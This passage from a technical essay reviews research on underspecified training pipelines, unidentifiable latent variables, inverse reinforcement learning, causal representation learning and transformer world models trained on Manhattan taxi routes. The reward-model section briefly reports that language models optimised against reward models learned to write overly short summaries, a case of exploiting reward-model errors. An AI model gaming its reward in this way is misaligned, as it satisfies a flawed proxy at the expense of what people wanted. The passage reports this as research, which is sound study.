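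D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar source risk. For a small tolerance $\epsilon$, these predictors belong to the set

$$\mathcal F^*=\Big\{f\in\mathcal F:\ R_S(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_S(g)+\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Underspecification is harmful when models in $\mathcal F^*$ behave differently on the target distribution. A pipeline can be underspecified even if its model class is well specified. Fixing the random starting point would make the pipeline return the same model each time, but the choice of that model would still be arbitrary.

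In one example, D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Its parameters are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. They generated the data from the model itself, so the model class is correct. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the data determine little beyond this difference. Infections grow by 10% a day if $D$ is 1 day and $\beta$ is 1.1, and also if $D$ is 20 days and $\beta$ is 0.15. But at the peak, about 0.4% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second. The forecast depends on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure starts.

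Nearly equal features also occur in genetics, where many variants tend to be inherited together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using one variant from every cluster of correlated variants, with a different selection each time. The predictors did about equally well on British participants in a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so a predictor's accuracy on the first group was a poor guide to its accuracy on the second.

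### Structural failures

Some cues mislead because of conditional shift rather than underspecification. In one set of photographs of skin lesions, doctors had drawn surgical ink around many of the lesions they judged cancerous, and a neural network learned to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the best predictor for the source has to use the ink. But in a clinic, the network is supposed to help doctors reach that judgement, so there is no ink yet, and its absence no longer suggests that a lesion is harmless.

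D'Amour and colleagues call a failure structural when the best source predictor must use a cue that misleads on the target. Similarly, the best predictor in the example from Tsipras and colleagues must use features that an adversary can reverse. In an underspecified failure, at least one of the best source predictors also does well on the target, but training does not favor it over the others.

Retraining a network several times can help distinguish the two explanations. If good source accuracy requires the cue, all retrained copies that reach that accuracy should rely on it and fail in much the same way. If it doesn't, the copies may rely on the cue to different degrees.

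### Retraining identical pipelines

To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same networks many times, in most cases changing only the random seed, which determines details including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the retrained networks had nearly equal accuracy on held-out source data, they compared them on stress tests, which measure behaviour that ordinary tests do not. They asked whether scores varied more on the stress tests than on the held-out data, whether held-out accuracy predicted stress-test scores, and whether the differences between networks were systematic rather than noise.

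For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network, on the ImageNet photographs. They also took a larger network, BiT, which other researchers had pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ordinary test images and ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

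| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some corruptions, the copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much as on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on corrupted ones. Pretraining on far more data raised accuracy on every test but did not remove the variation.

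The team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, even after accounting for the smaller number of images (287 compared with 3,712). Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. Copies of a network for skin conditions also varied more in accuracy for some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of this.

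The third domain was health records, where a network predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead using the records of 703,782 patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, five seeds for each of three designs, and their scores on the main accuracy measure ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. The scores fell and spread out under a stress test that shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not needed to diagnose the condition. These changes mostly concern hospital routine, so they should hardly affect a network that relies on physiology. Under the test, two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records.

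In a preliminary experiment, a version of the model trained without time-of-day data did just as well on the ordinary test. This is more direct evidence than the variation between seeds, because it shows that the model did not need the time of day to be accurate on the source distribution.

Language models gave similar results. The team pretrained BERT, an early language model, with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. To check for stereotypes, the team measured whether each model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, so a model could score well on the ordinary test without the stronger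 association.

### How much variation between seeds shows

If copies of a model with equal source scores differ under shift, fitting the source data does not require the worse behaviour, so at least part of the failure comes from underspecification. But this part may be small. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. A copy two standard deviations above the average would still recognise only about a quarter of the pixelated images. The variation shows that some predictors with the same ordinary accuracy do somewhat better under shift, but it does not show that any do well.

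The rest of the loss could be structural or could come from an inductive bias that all the copies share. Whether a failure counts as structural or underspecified also depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$. If the ink changes the best prediction for only one lesion in a thousand, a network that ignores it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy and would count as equally good.

Small test sets can create apparent differences too. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but copies that did well on one half of the test images did hardly any better than average on the other half. On an unlimited supply of test images, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.03 points, so the copies differed even less on the source distribution than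 their test scores did. Jordan did find real differences between copies under distribution shift. This agrees with the results of D'Amour and colleagues on ObjectNet, where they found more variation than randomly distributed errors would produce.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Averaging over all the candidates, instead of choosing one arbitrarily, can make predictions worse under covariate shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows this for Bayesian neural networks. Such a network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights, updates it according to how well each setting of the weights fits the data, and averages the predictions of all settings.

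In MNIST images, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of 0, so the training data provide no information about the weights on these pixels. In a Bayesian neural network, these weights therefore keep their prior distribution. The usual alternative is to select the single most probable setting of all the weights. With a typical prior, this amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, and it sets the corner weights to zero. If noise later brightens the corners, it changes the Bayesian network's predictions but not the ordinary network's. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any linear combination of inputs that never varies in training, such as $x_1-x_2$ in the example with equal features.

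In a linear model, averaging would remove the problem, because positive and negative random weights cancel. A ReLU unit, however, outputs zero instead of a negative number. If a weight $w$ has a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, and nothing else feeds into the unit, a pixel with value $x$ changes the unit's average output from 0 to

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,wx)\big]=\frac{\alpha|x|}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.4\,\alpha|x|.$$

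The noise therefore still affects the averaged prediction.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network was over 5 points more accurate than a conventionally trained network with the same architecture. On heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the conventional one 69%. Misspecification can't explain this reversal, because the conventional network belongs to the same model class and was much more accurate on the pixelated images.

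Izmailov and colleagues reduced the problem with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made the Bayesian networks more robust to most shifts, though they still did worse than ordinarily trained networks on images with altered contrast. The prior relies on the assumption that variation unseen in training is irrelevant, which is usually reasonable for noise in the corner of an image. For the two equal features, the same assumption gives each a weight of 0.5, so they cancel out whenever they disagree and the model's output favors neither label.

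### Finding predictors that retraining misses

Retraining with different seeds finds only the predictors that a pipeline tends to return. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, built a data set of images that each combine four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one tile is enough to determine the label. Standard training produced a network that used only the handwritten digit. It was 99.8% accurate when the digit determined the label and no better than guessing when another tile did. If networks trained from different seeds all used the digit, they would agree with one another, so comparing them would not reveal that the other three tiles could also be used to predict the training labels.

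Teney and colleagues instead train several models together and force them apart. For each pair of models, they penalise

$$\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

which is large when the same small changes to the input affect both outputs. On its own, this penalty led models to rely on different isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in realistic images. With eight models, some further training and a step that combines the best ones, the method produced a good predictor for every tile. Average accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained directly on data in which only the relevant tile mattered.

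Teney and colleagues also tested the method on Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Earlier work had found that the accuracy of complete networks on this task varies widely with the seed. For this test, Teney's team kept one network's internal features fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Its accuracy at the new hospitals was 68.4% and hardly changed with the seed. When they trained 12 classifiers on the same features and forced them to differ, the best reached 81.6%, a much better result that changing the seed had not revealed.

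The 81.6% is the score of the classifier that did best on labelled images from the new hospitals. Accuracy on source images would not have identified this classifier, but fewer than 1,000 of these labelled images would probably have been enough, since accuracy on a sample of that size closely tracked accuracy on the full set.

Measuring the degree of underspecification is also difficult. Teney and colleagues define it as the share of the model class taken up by the largest set of predictors that all fit the source data and disagree with one another on almost every target input. This definition can't be applied literally when there are only two labels, because at least two of any three predictors must agree on each input. As a practical measure, they suggest counting how many sufficiently different models one can train. They add that the diagnosis is "not a pass-or-fail test", because all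 but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent.

### Language and speech models

Grammar has a close counterpart to the two equal features. "The dog will chase the cat that can't swim" becomes a question under either of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary, because both rules move "will". For "The dog that can't swim will run", only the main-clause rule gives a correct question. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models on questions for which the rules agree and tested them on questions for which they differ.

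The study trained models with 50 random seeds on each training set, and every model scored perfectly on the source distribution. Some training sets also included sentences that the model only had to copy. When none of these sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, every run failed to learn the correct rule, but many runs learned it when nearly all of them did. With some training mixtures, the runs that settled on a rule scored either 0% or 100% on the new questions, depending on the seed.

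The copied sentences never showed how to turn such a sentence into a question, so both rules still fitted all the data. The sentences changed only which rule the models tended to learn. Even in the cases where all 50 seeds failed, the correct rule fits the source perfectly, so the test by random seed can make a failure look structural when it isn't.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split in arithmetic. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Single-layer networks of every width failed on the longer numbers, although they were perfect at the trained lengths. Larger networks, trained from hundreds of random seeds, split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded generally grew with network size. Increasing a network's size can therefore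 make success on longer numbers more likely, but does not guarantee it in any particular run.

In the most direct recent replication, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with 2 billion parameters to 460 hours of audiobooks, using six random seeds. The word error rates of the six resulting versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version that was best on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. Three versions of a model with 8 billion parameters differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

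All versions started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the training examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained without dropout, which suggests that the order of the examples was the main cause.

Ginjala and colleagues also examined how the amount of data affected how much accuracy gaps between demographic groups varied from seed to seed. Going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech increased this variation by 37%, and training for three passes through the data instead of one did not reduce it. With a larger and more varied set of 960 hours, many measures depended less on the seed. On the main measure, however, the difference between two single runs needed to exceed seed variation fell only from 0.30 to 0.28. The clean speech result is consistent with the argument that more data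 of the same kind can't settle the choice, but the effect of variety is less certain.

Most evidence from language model pretraining concerns how closely models agree on text, rather than how they perform under shift. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again in their predictions late in training, while smaller models never did. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters to support further work of this kind.

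Pretraining can affect later behaviour even when source scores are nearly equal. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which estimate how much people would like an answer and are used to train another language model. For each task and model size, with three of each, they trained 25 reward models, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Within each group of 25, the standard deviation of accuracy on source data was at most 1.2 points.

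Training a language model to earn high rewards changes its answers, which shifts the inputs that the reward models score. As this training went on, the reward models for a summarisation task agreed less about which summaries were best. They disagreed most when their pretraining seeds differed. Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, especially if each had a different pretraining seed, but it did not correct errors that all five shared. For example, language models trained for factual accuracy learned to write summaries that were too short. Comparing seeds would not have exposed this error, because all five reward models made it.

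## When data can identify a hidden variable

Models that predict the source data equally well can also give different values for an unobserved quantity. In Steinhardt's drinks example, the seller has no record of the temperature, so a model can forecast sales correctly and still be wrong about customers' tastes.

Suppose that half of all days are warm. On warm days customers value iced tea 3 units of money more than hot tea, and on cold days 1 unit less. If $v$ is the difference in value after allowing for price, a customer picks iced tea with probability $1/(1+e^{-v})$, a standard model of choice. The two drinks normally cost the same. The seller uses the formula with a single taste for all days. Because iced tea made up 61% of past sales, the fitted $v$ is 0.45, although the true average is 1:

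| | True share of iced tea | Seller's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prices, usual weather | 61% | 61% |
| Iced tea costs 2 units more | 39% | 18% |
| Usual prices, only warm days | 95% | 61% |

More sales at the usual prices would only confirm the 61%. If the records also covered the higher price and the seller estimated the effect of price, the model would fit both shares exactly but underestimate that effect by more than half. Steinhardt describes this distortion, in which the model assigns the drinks more similar values. Sales at a third price would expose the error. If iced tea were 2 units cheaper, the model would predict a share of 79%, but the true share would be 86%.

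Steinhardt gives timber auctions as a higher-stakes example. To predict how bidders would behave under new auction rules, the designer has to infer what the timber is worth to them. Steinhardt also notes that a utility function, which assigns each option a number, may not be able to represent people's preferences at all.

### Testing the claim about rich data

Narang replied that wrong inferences about latent variables come from too little data or data that are not rich enough, and that the second problem arises only in a misspecified model.

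The drinks example partly supports blaming the data. Suppose the seller switches to a correct model in which tastes differ between two kinds of day. Without temperatures or varied prices, the data are still a single number, 61%. Half the days at +3 and half at −1 would explain it, but so would +0.45 every day, so the correct model does not recover the tastes. However, if the seller records the temperature but leaves it out of the model, the data are sufficient and the inferred tastes are still wrong because the model is misspecified.

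It is also true that a shortage of data can mislead a well-specified model about latents, just as it misled the shop about the effect of its price. The remaining part of the claim, that plentiful data fail to identify latents only in a misspecified model, is false. Suppose an instrument gives a reading

$$y=z+e,$$

where $z$ is the quantity of interest and $e$ is the instrument's error. The two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and the analyst has to estimate their variances. Compare two possibilities:

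| Variance of $z$ | Variance of $e$ | Variance of the readings | Best guess of $z$ when $y=2$ | Readings beyond ±2 on a noiseless instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 5% |

The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which case is true. The best guess of $z$ is the reading multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from $z$, which is three quarters in one case and one quarter in the other. The remaining uncertainty about $z$ has a standard deviation of 0.87 in both cases, so an analyst who picked the wrong pair of variances would be just as confident as one who picked the right pair.

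The model class contains the true variances, so it is well-specified for the readings and even for the joint distribution of the readings and the hidden quantity. Steinhardt's statement that fitting a well-specified model eventually gives the right distribution of $z$ holds only if the data also identify the parameters.

A second reading of the same $z$, with independent noise, makes it possible to tell the two cases apart. The covariance between the two readings equals the variance of $z$, so it is 3 in one case and 1 in the other. With 100 pairs of readings, the estimated covariance is typically off by 0.5 or less, which is usually accurate enough to distinguish them. With 10 pairs, it can be off by 1.6, and the analyst just needs more data. The noise must be independent because an instrument that makes the same error each time it measures an object would only repeat its first reading.

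Data are rich enough to identify a hidden variable if any two explanations that disagree about it also imply different distributions of the data. Whether they do depends on what the analyst measures, not on how often.

### Where the claim holds

Narang's claim is right for some model classes. Two different quadratics cannot agree throughout even a short interval, so enough data from any interval determine all the coefficients. If a curve fitted to unlimited data from one interval predicts badly elsewhere, as the line fitted to the parabola does, the model class must be wrong. The same is true of every class in which two parameter settings that give the same predictions on a small region must be identical.

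But the inputs have to fill the region. Linear functions of two features belong to such a class, but if the two features are always equal, the inputs lie on a line and the data can't determine the individual weights. The parameters must also affect the predictions separately. The two variances affect single readings only through their sum, so no set of single readings could distinguish them.

The model class in the instrument example is already correct, so the usual remedy for misspecification, a better model class, does not apply. Defending the claim by calling any model with an unidentifiable latent variable misspecified would ignore this difference.

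### What repeated measurements reveal

Kotlarski's lemma, from 1967, shows that two readings of a hidden quantity $z$ with independent errors determine the entire distributions of $z$ and the errors, not just their variances, whether or not these distributions are normal. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) lists the conditions. The hidden quantity and the two errors must be jointly independent, one error must average zero, and the characteristic function of each distribution (its Fourier transform) must never be zero. The condition on the average is needed because adding a constant to $z$ and subtracting it from both errors leaves the readings unchanged. The condition on characteristic functions excludes, for example, a quantity spread evenly over a bounded range, but later work has relaxed this condition.

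Economists use the lemma to separate what all bidders in an auction share from what is particular to each. Often only some of the highest bids are on record. Ranking the bids makes their errors dependent, so the lemma no longer applies. Luo (2026), in *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics*, gives an argument that still works. Suppose the errors always lie between −1 and 1. Two readings of the same $z$ can differ by almost 2 only if one error is close to −1 and the other is close to 1. The higher reading minus 1 is then almost exactly $z$. Since the gap does not depend on $z$, the pairs with the largest gaps reveal the full distribution of $z$.

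Luo proves that the idea also works for unbounded errors whose tails are thinner than those of a normal distribution. It fails for two readings with normal errors because a large gap between the readings gives no information about the average of their errors, though Kotlarski's lemma covers that case.

Even when data identify a latent variable, maximum likelihood may not recover it. Ritov (2024), in *A mixture of a normal distribution with random mean and variance*, considers single readings whose noise level also varies in an unknown way. The latent variable $z$ is not identifiable in general, because normally distributed variation can be attributed to either $z$ or the noise, as in the two-variance example. It becomes identifiable if the analyst knows that $z$ is symmetric around zero and lies within fixed bounds, but an extension of maximum likelihood to such broad classes of distributions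 still gives the wrong answer.

In one of Ritov's examples, $z$ is always 0 and all the variation is noise, but the analyst knows only that $z$ lies within 1.96 of zero. Even with unlimited data, the method treats the 95% of readings inside that range as noise-free measurements of $z$, because assuming no noise fits each of them perfectly. With two readings for each $z$, $z$ is identifiable without any bounds, and maximum likelihood converges to the right answer as the data grow.

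### Rewards inferred from behaviour

The tea customers make one choice at a time. People who plan ahead are harder to interpret, because an action may be attractive in itself or only for what it leads to. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's rewards from their actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the model of the person is correct and that the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action $a$ in each situation $s$. They prove that the rewards are still not identifiable. For any function $v$ whatsoever, the reward

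$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here $\pi$ is the observed frequency of each action, $\lambda$ measures how random the person's choices are, $\gamma$ is how much they value the next step relative to the present one, and $\mathcal T$ gives the chance that an action leads to situation $s'$. With 100 possible situations, 100 numbers remain free, however long the observation lasts.

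Suppose someone walks to a café on half of all days, and $\lambda$ is 1. They may be indifferent to both the walk and the café, or the walk may have a utility of −1 for them and being at the café a utility of 1 when they set out. Their past behaviour would be the same in both cases. If the café closed and the walk only led back home, the indifferent person would still set out on half of all days, but the person who dislikes walking would do so on only 27%.

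Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy forecasts. People's decision rules change when policy changes, so a reward that only reproduces past behaviour is not enough to predict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues also prove that the reward becomes identifiable, up to a constant, if the observer sees behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Closing the café is a change of this kind. Like the second reading of $z$, it helps distinguish explanations that agreed before, because they now predict different behaviour.

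*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a checkable condition for whether a set of experts is varied enough to identify the reward. It also shows that data can sometimes be enough to act optimally in a new environment without identifying the reward, presumably because the remaining uncertainty does not matter there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats unidentifiable rewards and wrong models of behaviour as separate problems, both unlikely ever to disappear completely outside very narrow domains.

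### Flexible models and hidden causes

A more flexible model class is less likely to be misspecified, but it can make latents harder to identify. Suppose a program draws images from two independent standard normal quantities, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness. The rotated quantities

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and standard normal. A second program could start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, undo the rotation and then draw as before. It would produce exactly the same distribution of images, but each of its hidden quantities would affect both size and brightness.

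*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that any two or more independent latents with a probability density have alternatives that fit the data equally well. If the latents are not normal, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate the result, and transform back. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help. Identifiability fails because the model may use any nonlinear function. If the observations are instead linear mixtures of independent, non-normal sources, the data do identify the sources.

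Assumptions about the true process could still favour the right latents in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets, using six methods designed to separate hidden factors. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. This is the same problem as in an underspecified pipeline, except that here the models differ in what their latents represent. *Natural Latents*, a mathematical post on the Alignment Forum, considers two agents that make the same predictions and studies when one can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's.

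### Learning from interventions

Interventions can provide information about hidden variables that passive observation lacks. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by the problem of predicting how cells respond when biologists switch off several genes at once, given data on other combinations. Under the paper's assumptions, each intervention shifts the average of some hidden variables, and the shifts of combined interventions add up. An unknown nonlinear function then turns the hidden variables into the measurements.

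Suppose the hidden vector $z$ has a standard normal distribution in untreated cells, and intervention $e$ shifts its mean by $c_e$. If the unknown function is invertible, comparing how common a measurement $x$ is with and without the intervention gives

$$\log\frac{p_e(x)}{p_0(x)}=c_e\cdot z-\tfrac12\lVert c_e\rVert^2.$$

The data determine the left side, so each intervention gives one weighted sum of the hidden variables, with unknown weights. If there are as many linearly independent shifts as hidden variables, these sums determine $z$ up to a linear transformation. Since $z$ is standard normal, only a rotation or reflection remains undetermined. That ambiguity does not affect predictions for new combinations of the interventions already seen, so the model can predict those exactly.

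Identifying the hidden variables is not enough to predict the effect of every intervention. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, switching off gene 1 shifts one hidden variable by 1, switching off gene 2 shifts a second by 1, and switching off gene 3 shifts both by 1. Data on genes 1 and 2 are enough to identify both variables and to predict the effect of switching off both genes. Switching off gene 3 would have the same effect, but the data don't show that. On real data from combined gene perturbations, their method did better than earlier deep learning methods but only about as well as a linear version of itself.

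Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested methods of this kind on a physical device with known causes, a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They set the brightness of three colours and the angles of the two filters, and the methods had to recover these five inputs from the device's output.

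One method used 60,000 images, including 10,000 produced by intervening on each input. The average correlation between its recovered inputs and the true ones was 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real photographs. The real photographs did contain the necessary information, because an ordinary network trained on the true inputs could predict them from those photographs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, because the method assumes that the inputs determine the image exactly. Another method, which compares different sets of measurements, failed to separate the two filter angles even though a sensor measured one of them almost directly.

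### When the assumed structure is slightly wrong

Many identification theorems include a condition similar to fresh noise, which is that different parts of the observation are independent once the latent is known. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) gives a chest X-ray as a counterexample. The latent is the state of a patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in affects many regions of the image and may also depend on the disease. Two regions can therefore remain related even among patients whose cancer is in the same state.

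Suppose that $z$ has a variance of 3 and that the errors of its two readings each have a variance of 1. The errors also have a covariance of 0.5, which the analyst assumes to be zero. With more data, the estimated variance of $z$ then approaches 3.5 instead of 3, and the best guess of $z$ from a single reading of 2 becomes 1.75 instead of 1.5. The misspecified model gets the latent wrong, but how far off its estimate is depends on the size of the ignored covariance.

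Li and colleagues prove a version of this for nonlinear models. They divide the observation into three blocks. From the joint distribution of the blocks they construct an operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix, whose spectral values (the counterpart of eigenvalues) distinguish the states of the latent. A violation of size at most $P$ moves these values by at most $\kappa P$, where $\kappa$ measures the operator's sensitivity. If the values are far enough apart to remain distinguishable, the data still identify the latent exactly, up to an invertible relabelling. Otherwise the error is at most

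$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\kappa P+\hat\kappa\hat P}{c},$$

where the hats mark the same quantities for the fitted model, and $c$ measures how strongly a change in the latent changes the distribution of one block.

The condition for exact recovery is demanding. If a latent varies continuously, neighbouring states usually have nearly equal spectral values, and even a small violation could cause one state to be mistaken for another. The bound on the error applies more widely, but $P$ depends on the hidden variable, so an analyst has to assume a value for $P$. In the example with two readings, nothing in the data distinguishes a covariance of 0.5 between the errors from extra variance in $z$. On simulated data with noise that depended on the latent, the method of Li and colleagues recovered the latents better than five existing methods.

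### Robust agents and causal models

These theorems concern which hidden structure the data determine. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead examines what an agent must have learned if it performs well under many shifts.

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree in 90% of cases. Either $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$, and the source data look the same in either case. Then someone sets $X$ to 1. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.9, and the change is a covariate shift. If $Y$ causes $X$, then $Y$ is still 1 with probability 0.5, and the change is a conditional shift. An agent that must predict $Y$ well after every such change therefore needs to know which variable causes the other.

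An observer can even extract this knowledge from the agent's choices. Let $p$ be the probability that $Y$ is 1 after someone sets $X$ to 1. Tell the agent that with probability $q$ someone will set $Y$ to 0, and that otherwise someone will set $X$ to 1. Then $Y$ is 1 with probability $(1-q)p$, and an optimal agent stops predicting 1 when this falls below one half, at

$$q=1-\frac1{2p}.$$

If the agent switches at $q=0.44$, then $p$ is 0.9. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model, including variables that the agent never observes, as long as these affect its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall. They also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these shifts.

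Training data that do not determine the causal structure therefore cannot guarantee robustness to all these shifts, whatever the model class or training method. But the theorem assumes that the agent is robust to every mixture of interventions that set, shift or otherwise alter any single variable by a fixed rule, and that its decisions do not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal model. A network that withstands only blurred images or small changes to pixels may have learned very little of it.

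### Judging latents by their predictions in other settings

Steinhardt proposes judging a fitted model by its predictions in many counterfactual settings (ones that could have arisen but did not), and this test applies to latent variables too. If the predictions are good, the model must be right about any aspect of the latent variable that would make a measurable difference in one of these settings. In the example with two variances, more single readings from the same instrument would not reveal a mistake, but readings from a noiseless instrument would. The quality of the test therefore depends on whether the settings include one in which rival explanations predict different results.

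Some aspects of a latent make no difference in any setting, such as a constant added to every reward in Zhao's model of human preferences. The test cannot determine these aspects, which does not matter for prediction but could matter to a scientist who wants to know what the latent is.

A reader of the post objected that a wide range of settings might still not reveal causes. For example, siblings' eye colours are correlated in most populations, but neither causes the other. Only an intervention, such as giving one sibling coloured contact lenses, would distinguish the correlation from a causal effect. Steinhardt had asked that the settings include the relevant intervention when the question is causal. Richens and Everitt's result supports this, since a causal model is required for robustness to interventions specifically.

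Counterfactuals can expose misspecification but do not remove it. If the tea seller's model assumes a single taste for all days, no setting of the model predicts sales correctly at every price and temperature, so the counterfactual test would reject every setting without supplying a better model. The test can also reject a model whose hidden variables are correct. In the gene example, such a model would still fail on gene 3, because predictions also depend on how each intervention acts on those variables.

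For these reasons, the proposal works better as a guide to collecting data than as a training objective. An analyst can work out in which setting the remaining explanations would make different predictions, then find or create that setting. The tea seller, for example, could record temperatures and deliberately vary prices.

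## Sequence models that predict well without the right world model

In most applications, nobody can check a model's hidden variables against the truth, but researchers can when the training data come from a system with known rules, such as a street map, a board game or a planetary orbit. Several teams have trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from such systems. They then tested whether the network had acquired a world model, meaning an internal representation of the system's states and how each leads to the next.

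### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from records of where Manhattan taxi rides began and ended. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move in between. They trained a transformer to predict the next item in these sequences, without giving it the map.

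The team constructed the routes in three ways and trained a separate model on each set. The first set contained the shortest path between each pair of points. The second contained "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly altering the street lengths, much as traffic would. The third contained random walks through the streets.

All three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for origins and destinations that were not paired in training, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

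Vafa and colleagues then drew a street map from each model's routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and added an imaginary street only where a route didn't fit any real street. For the model trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional errors could not account for this, because a map drawn from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate was much closer to the real one.

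Choosing the endpoints at random was itself a distribution shift, because real taxi trips start and end in some places more often than in others. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%.

### Why single moves are a weak test

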